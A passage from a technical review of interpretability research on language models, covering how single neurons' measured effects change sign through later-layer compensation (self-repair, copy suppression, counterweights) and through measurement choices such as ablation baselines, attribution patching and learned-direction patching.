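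The two replacements changed the stream by vectors of almost equal length, and their direct contributions to 7 over 5 were 0.022 and 0.023 nat, so the difference between them didn't come from their direct effects. Huang and Liu suspected that the MLPs in layers 34 and 35, the last two, caused it, so they clamped those MLPs' outputs at their values from the run with the dose but no replacement. This reduced the gap between the two replacements from 0.119 to 0.0025 nat.

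| MLP outputs held fixed | Effect of replacing head 26 (nat) | Effect of replacing the other 31 heads (nat) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +0.153 | +0.034 |
| Layer 34 | +0.088 | +0.062 |
| Layer 35 | +0.069 | +0.010 |
| Both | +0.033 | +0.031 |

With both MLP outputs fixed, the two replacements had nearly the same effect. When the MLPs could respond, they more than quadrupled the effect of head 26. The effect of the other heads barely changed because the two MLPs' responses opposed each other. Holding layer 34 fixed nearly doubled that effect, while holding layer 35 fixed removed most of it.

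A second prompt shows that the role of layer 34's MLP depends on whether layer 35's MLP can respond. When layer 35's could respond, letting layer 34's respond as well increased the effect of the other 31 heads by 0.011 nat. When layer 35's was held fixed, letting layer 34's respond reduced the effect by 0.012 nat. Layer 34 feeds into layer 35, so one plausible interpretation is that layer 34's own response opposed the replacement, but layer 35's reaction to that response more than made up for it.

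These effects are small. Huang and Liu calculated the result of each single clamp from saved states instead of generating new replies. They could do this because no attention or MLP layer follows layer 35's MLP, and the numerical errors they found were far smaller than the effects. On the second prompt, 7 led 5 by about 10.9 nats before the dose, and every reply remained 17.

To see whether the pattern would recur, Huang and Liu fixed the neuron, head and dose in advance and tried twelve new wordings. They required the unedited answer to be 17, and only one wording qualified. Five gave 15, three gave other numbers and three hit the length limit without a clear choice. In the qualifying wording, clamping the two MLPs reduced the gap between the replacements from 0.147 to 0.010 nat, and the answer stayed 17. The evidence for the later MLPs' role in this gap therefore comes from three prompts,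 and the evidence for a change of answer comes from one. Huang and Liu acknowledge that requiring 17 was stricter than necessary for comparing 7 and 5.

### Natural activations transfer little

These interventions show what happens when an experimenter changes the neuron, but not how much the neuron contributes when the prompt changes the model's preference. To test this, Huang and Liu replaced the neuron's activation with the value recorded under a different instruction, then measured how far the output moved towards the distribution for that instruction. On their scale, 0 means no progress, 1 means a complete match, and a negative value means movement away.

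For ordinary requests and requests for equal chances, the scores were 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001 in the three checkpoints. The scale can understate a real change in log-odds. In Huang and Liu's example with two possible answers, moving the log-odds from −16 to −4, halfway to +8, scores only 0.065. But the change in probability was also small. Turning one distribution into the other would require shifting roughly two-thirds of the probability, and the median replacement shifted between 1.1% and 1.6%.

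The average is small partly because effects in opposite directions cancel. Between 7% and 13% of replacements shifted more than 10% of the probability, some towards the target distribution and others away from it. On a related measure, the average size of the effect in the first checkpoint was 0.056, but the signed average was −0.012. Huang and Liu could predict these effects well by scaling the effect of zeroing the neuron by the natural change in its activation.

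Replacing more of the model's state worked better. On ten pairs of ordinary and random-number requests, replacing the whole residual stream at layer 29 gave scores of 0.42 in Qwen3-4B and 0.35 in Qwen3-8B, while replacing only the selected neuron's activation gave −0.06 and −0.04.

The result was similar when an earlier number in the conversation changed. The change moved the neuron's natural activation by 4.9 units in Qwen3-4B, more than twice the dose that had changed the answer from 17 to 15. Yet replacing the activation transferred almost none of the resulting change in preference. A separate test fixed the first digit of the answer and replaced the keys and values stored at the earlier number. It scored 0.753 and 0.903 in the two models. Most of the information about the earlier number apparently reaches the answer without passing through this neuron.

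Che and Li (2026, *Does the Model Use the Feature?*) found a similar gap between changing a behaviour and explaining it. They studied learned directions in Gemma 2 2B that track whether the model recognises a person, film or other named thing. Strongly adding the "unknown" direction raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Swapping that direction's natural values between matched questions transferred only about 0.12 of the natural difference, and doing the same with the "known" direction transferred about 0.05. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

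Che and Li attribute the gap to additions that push a direction far outside its natural range. That explanation fits Huang and Liu's results less well, because their intervention was only a quarter the size of a typical natural change. The answer changed because the prompt was already near a tie, while the natural differences between instructions were much larger than one neuron could account for. Sixteen control neurons also had small effects in the instruction tests, consistent with the information being spread across many components.

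## Later components that oppose a neuron's signal

Removing a component that strongly supports a token often reduces the token's likelihood by less than the loss of the component's direct effect alone would, because later components change their outputs and make up part of the difference. This compensation is called self-repair. One possible reason for it is that later components oppose the signal even when the model runs normally, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. A neuron's total effect would then depend on how strongly later components oppose it in each context.

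### The Hydra effect

In 2022, Wang and colleagues ablated attention heads in GPT-2 Small that copy a name to the output, and found that other heads took over part of the copying. They suspected that training with dropout had made the model robust to missing components. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

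McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer's attention by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, then measured how the later layers' direct contributions to the most likely token's logit changed. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLP layers had often been lowering the token's logit before the ablation, and they lowered it less afterwards.

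For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs' share grew with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of the response. At that layer, the direct effect of the ablated attention output explained 92% of the variance in the response.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to distinguish two kinds of compensation. Suppose an earlier component normally adds u to a token's logit. An erasing component adds the opposite of whatever the earlier one adds, so it normally adds −u. A repairing component normally adds nothing, but adds u if the earlier signal disappears. Ablating the earlier component raises the later one's contribution by u in both cases, from −u to 0 for an erasing component and from 0 to u for a repairing one. The rise alone therefore doesn't show whether the later component was already opposing the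 signal.

### Copy suppression

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small is a well-understood example of a component that opposes others in the intact model. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that the head lowers a token's logit when earlier layers predict that token and it has already appeared in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

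The head's weights fit this description. For about 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, a token that the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of its output that suppresses the token it attends to, and only for tokens that the model was already predicting strongly. On a large sample of web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output distribution.

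Copy suppression could make a neuron's effect depend on earlier words. Suppose a neuron in an early layer promotes "love". Head 7 may cancel some of the increase by attending to an earlier "love", which it can do only if the word has already appeared. If the head removed more than the neuron added, the neuron's total effect on "love" would be negative. McDougall and colleagues didn't test this for single neurons, and they say they can't explain exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

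McDougall and colleagues tested how much head 7 contributes to self-repair on Wang and colleagues' task. The prompts mention two people, such as John and Mary, then say that Mary gave something to someone, so the next word should be "John". Three heads copy "John" to the output. Ablating them left head 7 and a similar head in layer 11 with less to suppress, and the weaker opposition from these two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads had no large negative effect in the intact model but began to support "John" after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues call these backup heads and conclude that they work by a different mechanism.

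### Self-repair in ordinary text

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested whether self-repair also occurs outside such narrow tasks. In several model families, the researchers replaced the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from unrelated text. For most of the smaller models, they used a million tokens from a large and varied text collection. They calculated self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

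Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. The repair was much smaller than the head's direct effect for some tokens and larger for others, so removing a head that directly supported the correct token sometimes made that token more likely.

The final normalisation causes part of this. Let S and S′ be the numbers it divides the stream by before and after the ablation. If no other component responds:

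change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% difference in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on about 91% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

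Across many layers, normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough figure, partly because they had to cap extreme values. Their summary describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Later MLP neurons can also oppose a component's signal. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. To look for it, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and found the neuron that did the most to offset the loss on each token. That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. In Llama-7B, one of the last layer's 11,008 neurons was often enough to restore 10% of an ablated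 head's direct effect.

The neurons responsible for self-repair varied between prompts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, so their changes partly cancelled. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanistic explanation.

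They also increased a signal instead of removing it, by adding one GPT-2 Medium head's output back into the head's own input. The more they added, the more the head's direct effect fell. So, at least for this head, opposition varied with the strength of the signal rather than appearing only when the signal was lost.

### Varying the signal instead of deleting it

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue, contrary to Rushing and Nanda, that self-repair has a single explanation: later components already oppose the signal before any ablation. A single deletion can't distinguish a component that switches on after a loss from one that responds in proportion to the signal, so they changed the signal in steps.

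They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. They kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer's word forms (such as "true" and "True") minus the average logit of the wrong answer's word forms.

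In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, carry much of this verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin by 53% to 57%. This replacement reverses the core's signal, so if the margin changes linearly, removing the signal would reduce the margin by about half as much.

In this study, the dose λ is a position on a scale, not an amount added to an activation. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and −2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2, and at dose λ the activation on the true statement becomes 2 + 4λ.

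| λ | Core activation on the true statement | Core's signal |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6 | normal |
| 0 | 2 | removed |
| −1 | −2 | inverted |
| −7 | −26 | inverted and seven times as strong |

Ahmad and colleagues treat −1 to +1 as the natural range because real statements produce the activations at both ends. Ordinary ablations also place the core on this scale, but its position varies from pair to pair.

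They then measured how much a later unit contributes at each λ. A unit is either a neuron or another fixed direction in the weights of an attention head or MLP layer. The measurement uses two interventions, one inside the other:

1. They set the core to the same λ on both statements. At λ = 0.5 in the example, its activation is 4 on the true statement and 0 on the false one.
2. They recorded the later unit's activation on the partner statement, inserted it into the run on the original statement, and let the rest of the model recompute.

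The resulting drop in the margin is the unit's contribution, E, which is a total effect. E is positive if the unit supports the correct answer and negative if the unit opposes it.

### Counterweights and relays

Within the natural range, Ahmad and colleagues found that a unit's contribution approximately follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal about whether the statement is true. The slope, γ, measures how the unit's contribution changes with the core's signal. A unit is a counterweight if its slope is negative, because its contribution moves against the core's signal, and a relay if its slope is positive.

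Suppose own is +1 and γ is −3.

| λ | Contribution |
|---|---|
| +1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| 1/3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| −1 | 1 + 3 = +4 |

This unit opposes the correct answer in the intact model and supports it when the core's signal is removed. A researcher doing an ablation study might conclude that the unit had switched on to replace the core, although it follows the same rule in both cases.

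Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. MLP neurons made up 49 of the 68 (35 counterweights and 14 relays). One relay, neuron 15192 in layer 27 of Qwen, contributed +0.20 to the margin on false statements when λ was +1 and +0.10 when it was −1, so its support for the correct answer weakened as the core's signal reversed.

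Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at λ = +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, but only with separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a single intercept, the predictions for Mistral were worse than simply using each unit's average.

The units also opposed the core in the base versions of the models, before instruction tuning, so instruction tuning didn't create the opposition.

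Normalisation explains little of the change in these units' contributions. It could account for at most 4.5% in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Rescaling also couldn't change a contribution from opposing to supporting, because it multiplies every contribution by the same positive number. Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30% is compatible with this result because they used a different intervention. They removed a head's normal output, which tends to shorten the stream, whereas Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with another value, which sometimes lengthened it.

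### Where the featured neurons change sign

Ahmad and colleagues highlight one counterweight from each model. All four oppose the correct answer in the intact model and support it at λ = −7. The table shows the sum of each neuron's contributions on true and false statements, and the last column gives an estimate of where that sum crosses zero.

| Neuron | λ = +1 | λ = −1 | λ = −7 | Sign changes near |
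|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 23, neuron 8972 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 | λ = −0.5 |
| Gemma, layer 38, neuron 7088 | −2.1 | +1.1 | +3.9 | λ = −0.4 |
| Mistral, layer 31, neuron 8773 | −1.5 | +0.07 | +3.2 | λ = −0.9 |
| Qwen, layer 27, neuron 13033 | −5.7 | −1.0 | +8.7 | λ = −1.3 |

The Llama and Gemma neurons change sign inside the natural range, and the Mistral neuron changes sign at the edge of that range. The Qwen neuron still opposes the correct answer when the core's signal is fully inverted, and supports it only when the core is outside the natural range. Of the 68 units with a reliable slope, 21 change sign inside the range and 32 only beyond it. Thirteen of the 21 are in Llama, where all the slopes are very small.

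The Gemma neuron's measured effect depends heavily on the range of λ. Its output direction promotes the word "wrong", yet the neuron opposes the correct answer on both true and false statements. Its contribution rises from −2.1 to +1.1 as λ goes from +1 to −1, and reaches +3.9 at λ = −7. Extending the fitted line to λ = −7 would give about +9.7, so the response has levelled off. The +3.9 figure comes from an extreme intervention and is weak evidence of how the neuron behaves on real text.

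The fitted contributions of all four neurons are still negative at λ = 0, so removing the core's signal weakens their opposition but doesn't make any of them support the correct answer. Their contributions become positive only when the core's signal favours the wrong answer, because opposing the core then means supporting the correct one. A few units in Llama change sign before the signal is fully removed, as in the worked example, but their slopes are no larger than 0.007.

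### How strong is the evidence for a fixed response?

Ahmad and colleagues labeled units by the tokens their output directions most promote or suppress, and kept those whose labels included words related to truth or falsity. They used only the weights, so they didn't pick units for responding to the core, but this method misses any unit that affects the verdict without such a label. In Qwen, 6,310 directions had suitable labels, and the fits cover only 16 of them. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays therefore describes this selection and may not be typical of later neurons.

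The straight line is also only an approximation. A curve through the same three fitted points predicted the two held-out doses much better, although the curvature was small. Both held-out doses lie between fitted ones, so the test shows that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly linear. Most of the lines fail to predict the response outside the natural range.

Averaging could also hide abrupt changes. If a unit switches on suddenly, but at a different λ for each statement, its average contribution over hundreds of statements could still appear to rise linearly. The results make a single threshold shared by all statements unlikely, but they don't show that the response is gradual for each statement.

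The weights are some evidence that the response is built into the model. Ahmad and colleagues compared the core's output direction with the directions each later unit reads, and scored the match against 2,000 random units in the same layer. Units with a closer match tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the score predicted the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it isn't specific to the slope.

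The score also has no sign, so it can't show whether a later component opposes a neuron's signal or relays it. A gated neuron can pass on the same write with opposite signs in different contexts, so it could in principle oppose the signal in one context and relay it in another. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task at one answer position, so they didn't test this possibility.

A slope can also depend on what other components do. In Mistral, changing both core neurons together at the smaller doses moved the opposing units by more than the sum of the effects of changing each neuron separately. If each unit responded to each core neuron with its own fixed slope, the combined effect would equal that sum.

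### Where the two accounts conflict

In both accounts, some later components oppose a signal in the intact model. Examples are copy suppression, anti-erasure neurons and the late MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues studied. Patrawala and colleagues found similar opposition between whole adjacent layers. Ahmad and colleagues add to this by showing that the opposition from particular units changes smoothly as the signal changes.

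Backup heads are harder to classify. McDougall and colleagues distinguish them from heads that suppress copying, while Ahmad and colleagues count many of them as counterweights. In GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues varied two of the name-copying heads on the same task and measured ten later heads from the published studies. The responses of seven heads fit a line, all with negative slopes, and Wang and colleagues had labelled five of those seven as backups. The copy-suppression head had a slope of −0.886, seven times the size of the next largest.

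A component can have a negative slope without opposing the correct answer in the intact model. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral, for example, has an intercept of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so its fitted contribution is +0.095 at λ = 0 and almost zero at λ = +1. An ablation would make it look like a dormant backup, but it was already responding to the core, and that response cancelled its own support for the correct answer. Some backup heads may work in the same way, which would fit McDougall and colleagues' observation that these heads have little negative effect before the ablation. The two groups would still differ in how they influence the output, which the slope doesn't measure.

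A component can follow a simple rule even if its response looks irregular while other components are free to change. One of the other three heads, the copy-suppressing head in layer 11, is an example. Its contribution first fell and then rose as the signal changed. It seems to receive much of the signal through the copy-suppressing head in layer 10. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled the layer-10 head together with the two name-copying heads, the layer-11 head's response became nearly linear, with R² rising from 0.41 to 0.97.

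The disagreement is over whether this explains self-repair in general. Rushing and Nanda saw large differences between individual tokens in varied text, while Ahmad and colleagues averaged over closely matched statements, which removes much of that variation. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that some of the noise comes from replacing an output with one from random text, which gives a different dose each time. That could explain why repair of the same component varies, but not why normalisation contributes to repair. Their experiments also didn't test whether the same neurons respond across varied text, and they acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that stay inactive until an ablation. Showing that such components aren't needed to explain self-repair would require the same dose experiment on individual tokens of ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found the noise.

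## Measurement choices that create or hide a change of sign

Both the size and the sign of a neuron's measured effect can depend on the reference value used in the ablation, the estimation method, the strength of the intervention, the output measure and the choice of prompts.

### The baseline of an ablation

Replacing a neuron's activation a with a baseline b removes (a − b) × v from the residual stream, where v is the neuron's output weight vector. The choice of baseline can therefore change the sign of the measured effect. Suppose each unit of activation directly adds 1 to the logit of "tea", and the activation is 0.5 on one prompt but averages 1.2 over many prompts. On that prompt, replacing the activation with zero directly lowers the logit by 0.5, while replacing it with the average directly raises the logit by 0.7.

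| Baseline | Change in activation | Change in logit of "tea" | Apparent role of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | promotes "tea" |
| 1.2 (mean) | +0.7 | +0.7 | suppresses "tea" |

Both measurements are correct, but they use different baselines. Zero ablation compares the neuron's write with no write, while mean ablation compares it with the neuron's usual write. On this prompt, the neuron promotes "tea" less than usual.

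Mean ablation can also create a sign change between contexts. If the activation is 0.5 in one context and 2 in another, mean ablation raises the "tea" logit by 0.7 in the first and lowers it by 0.8 in the second, although the neuron promotes "tea" in both. Replacing the activation with its value from another prompt can have the same effect, which is harder to notice because each value is a different baseline. This probably explains why Huang and Liu's layer-34 neuron seemed to change sign between wordings.

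A simple check is to divide the change in the output by the change in the activation. If a sign change disappears after this division, it came from the baseline. The ratio is +1 in all of these examples, but it may vary for large changes because later layers don't respond linearly.

The choice of baseline can also hide an effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals, each with two options. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero reduced the correct option's logit lead over the other option by 27%. Replacing their activations with values from other capital questions, or with the mean of those values, had almost no effect. The activations barely varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53, so these replacements changed them about twenty times less than zeroing did.

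The twelve neurons apparently supply a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on but that does not identify the correct capital. Zero ablation alone would have suggested that these neurons store the fact, while mean ablation alone would have suggested that they do nothing.

### Direct logit attribution and erased writes

Researchers often use direct logit attribution, which calculates a component's direct contribution to the logits from its write and the unembedding. This method doesn't account for later components that remove the write. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case of such removal in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model. The component was an attention head in the first layer, but the calculation is the same for a neuron.

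To track how much of the head's write w remained in the residual stream r, they calculated a projection ratio:

projection ratio = (r · w) / ‖w‖²

A ratio of 1 means the whole write is present, and 0 means none is. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to the first head and together removed a median of 91% of its write. In a quarter of cases they removed at least 113%, which by itself would leave a small vector pointing the other way.

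Janiak and colleagues then removed the first head's write from the inputs that these six heads copy. The ratio after the third layer's attention was now 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to the write.

They also compared the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens. When the first head appeared to raise one token's logit relative to the other's, the erasing heads tended to lower it, with a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution. Direct attribution would therefore usually exaggerate this head's effect, and would give the wrong sign only where the erasure was unusually strong.

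In one example, the model had to complete "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". According to direct attribution, the first head favoured "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed about the same, whereas those of the other large contributors changed a lot.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head doesn't directly contribute to the prediction. The test shows that the head isn't using the prompt to choose "bottom", but it doesn't rule out an effect, because a nearly constant write can still matter, as the zeroed neurons in Qwen3-0.6B did.

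The most direct check is to remove the neuron's write, let the later layers recompute, and compare the result with the write's direct contribution. Janiak and colleagues also recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers. Averaging removes misleading contributions from constant writes, but it can cancel real effects that vary with context.

### Gradients and finite changes

Testing every neuron by intervention often takes too much computation. In the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect by multiplying the planned change in activation by the slope of the output measure with respect to that activation. One backward pass gives these slopes for every neuron.

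*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation, where the slope is close to zero at the starting point but not further along. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and the first has a score 6 higher than the second. The first token's attention weight is 0.998. Reversing the scores lowers that weight by 0.995, but the slope at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.03. Saturation alone makes an effect look too small, but it can also change the sign of an estimated total if it shrinks the estimate for one route and not for an opposing route.

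An estimate of a neuron's total effect can more easily have the wrong sign when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is +0.1. The direct effect is easy to estimate, but the indirect effect is harder because it passes through many nonlinear steps. An error of slightly more than 0.1 in the indirect effect can make the estimated total negative.

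| Overestimate of the indirect effect | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated total effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| 10% | −0.99 | +0.01 |
| 20% | −1.08 | −0.08 |

A 10% error makes the neuron look ten times less important than it is, and a 20% error reverses its sign.

To handle saturation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after them. This corrects the estimate when the researcher patches an attention query or key directly, but not when they patch an earlier neuron whose output changes those queries and keys.

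One method for handling cancellation repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. If a layer was cancelling a neuron's direct effect, blocking the gradient there reveals that effect. The method then averages the absolute values of the estimates, so the result can flag an overlooked neuron but can't give the sign of its effect.

They also found that, among components with any direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77. For three of the MLP neurons that the method most underestimated, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. In the first two, later layers must have cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation was between indirect routes.

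*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a case where attribution patching got the sign wrong, though for whole layers of a robot-control model rather than single neurons. When the researchers changed the direction word in an instruction, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect than for any other type of change they tried, but the real intervention had a negative effect.

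Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a warning sign for such errors. If m is the output measure, its change after a dose δ to one neuron is approximately:

change ≈ slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

The slope and curvature are the first and second derivatives of m at the starting activation. Attribution patching estimates the change in m using only the first term of the Taylor expansion, the slope times the dose. The second term is half the curvature times the dose squared. Zhang and Wang's reliability score is the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. With a slope of 1, a curvature of −3 and a dose of 1, attribution patching gives an estimate of +1. The second term is −1.5, so the score is 1.5 and the corrected estimate is −0.5. A score near or above 1 means that the attribution patching estimate may have the wrong size or sign.

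In 3,600 measurements on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The second term doesn't always improve the estimate. On a name-prediction task in the same model, adding it once increased the average error for the five most important components from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%.

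Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to later layers rather than to the nonlinearity at the component itself, but their neuron results don't fit this explanation well. The correction reduced the error by 56% to 67% for changes to pre-activations, but by only 2% to 7% for changes to activations. Pre-activations and activations differ only by the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang suggest that the output responds almost linearly to the activation itself, in which case a plain gradient may often be adequate. Running the intervention is still safer for a neuron that seems to change sign.

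### Replacement gradients

Jafari and colleagues introduced RelP (relevance patching) in 2025. It changes the backward pass instead of adding a correction, and treats the network as linear around the current input by freezing each nonlinear step. For example, GELU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input. RelP holds this factor fixed, whereas an ordinary gradient accounts for how it changes.

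The two methods can give opposite signs. Suppose a later GELU neuron has a pre-activation of −1.5, which is in the dip of the curve.

| Change in pre-activation | Actual change in activation | Ordinary gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −0.013 | −0.013 | +0.007 |
| +1.5 (to zero) | +0.100 | −0.191 | +0.100 |

Here, the ordinary gradient gives the correct sign for the small change but the wrong sign for setting the input to zero, and RelP does the reverse. RelP's smoother estimates can therefore help find neurons whose removal matters, but they don't replace testing the effect of a small change.

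RelP also holds attention weights fixed, so it misses part of the effect of a neuron that acts by switching a later attention head on or off. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests a variant that includes effects through attention weights.

Integrated gradients, another alternative, averages the slope at several points between two inputs, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes. With a single step, it is the same as attribution patching. With enough steps, the result equals the true effect of changing one neuron's activation, provided only that activation moves along the path. A common faster version moves the whole input, which changes the other neurons too, so the result no longer describes an intervention on one neuron.

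These methods largely agree on which neurons matter most. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia models and found that RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. Another of their comparisons found that two rankings shared 42 of the top 50 neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 200 neurons chosen with RelP reproduced agreement behaviour almost perfectly, and that RelP beat integrated gradients in nearly every setting.

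Agreement on the top-ranked neurons is weak evidence that a method gets signs right, because those neurons have large estimated effects. False signs are most likely when a neuron's effects through different routes nearly cancel, which makes the estimate small.

### Doses outside the natural range

A large change to a neuron's activation can have the opposite effect to a small change in the same direction, for instance because the large change turns on a later neuron that counteracts the first neuron's output. A large change can also produce an effect that the model's own activations never produce.

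Che and Li tested this with the "unknown" direction in Gemma 2 2B. The model had declined more questions when they steered it strongly, adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream. They then changed the direction's value only at the last token of the name in the question. Setting it near the top of its natural range changed the share of declined questions by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the value that strong steering reaches, which is above its natural range, raised the share by 12 points.

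They also asked about the same thing by a common name and by a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual state at the name from the common-name prompt to the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points of that difference, but copying only the "known" direction's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The direction therefore carried almost none of the relevant information present at that position.

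A value that a model produces naturally can have very different effects in two contexts. In each of two models, Che and Li computed another direction by taking the difference between the average states for known and unknown names. They copied values along this direction from prompts about unknown names into prompts about known ones (installation), and the reverse (removal). They expressed each effect as a fraction of the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt in how often the model declined.

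| Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |

If the direction had the same linear effect in every context, the two fractions would be equal. Che and Li suggest that later components may compensate for the removal in Llama. A threshold could also contribute, since each response is either a refusal or not.

These experiments studied learned directions rather than neurons, and none found a change of sign, but the same precautions apply to neurons. An experimenter should record the activation's natural range, test several values within it, and both increase and decrease the activation. If a reversal appears only outside that range, it is a response to the intervention and may not be evidence of how the model behaves on normal text.

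### Patching along a learned direction

Even values taken from real prompts can put the model in an unnatural state if the experimenter inserts them along a poorly chosen direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this problem an interpretability illusion.

Suppose that neuron P has an activation of −1 on one prompt and +1 on another, while neuron Q has an activation of 0 on both. P distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output. Each unit of activation in Q would raise the logit of "tea" by 1. Patching either neuron alone from the second prompt into the first therefore leaves the output unchanged. An experimenter may instead patch along a combination of the two, replacing only the component of their activations along a chosen direction.

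| Direction (P, Q) | Activations after patching | Change in logit of "tea" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0, +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | 0, −1 | −1 |

Along the diagonals, the difference in P moves Q to a value that it has on neither prompt, and the two diagonals give opposite signs. A search for the direction with the largest effect will favour such diagonals. Che and Li explain that real cases arise among an MLP layer's activations, where the second weight matrix maps many combinations to zero. These combinations write nothing and play the role of P.

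Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this account in a 2024 reply. They argued that even an intuitive and correct explanation can count as an illusion under the original definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree about when such a patch should count against an explanation, not about the arithmetic of the toy example.

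*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a related problem in attention. When the researchers swapped a whole internal state between prompts, freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect, so most of it didn't depend on changes in attention. But much of the unintended effect of learned directions came from changing the attention weights at the position of the answer. One possible reason is that a learned direction can move an attention score far enough to make a nearly ignored token important, which swapping the whole state doesn't do.

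Patching one neuron does not require searching for a direction, because the neuron's activation is a single coordinate. However, patching can still combine one prompt's activation with another prompt's residual stream in a way that no real input would. To test a direction across several neurons, a researcher can check whether each neuron's patched activation lies between its values on the two prompts, and whether patching the neurons that differ most between the prompts has the same effect.

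### Logits, logit differences and probabilities

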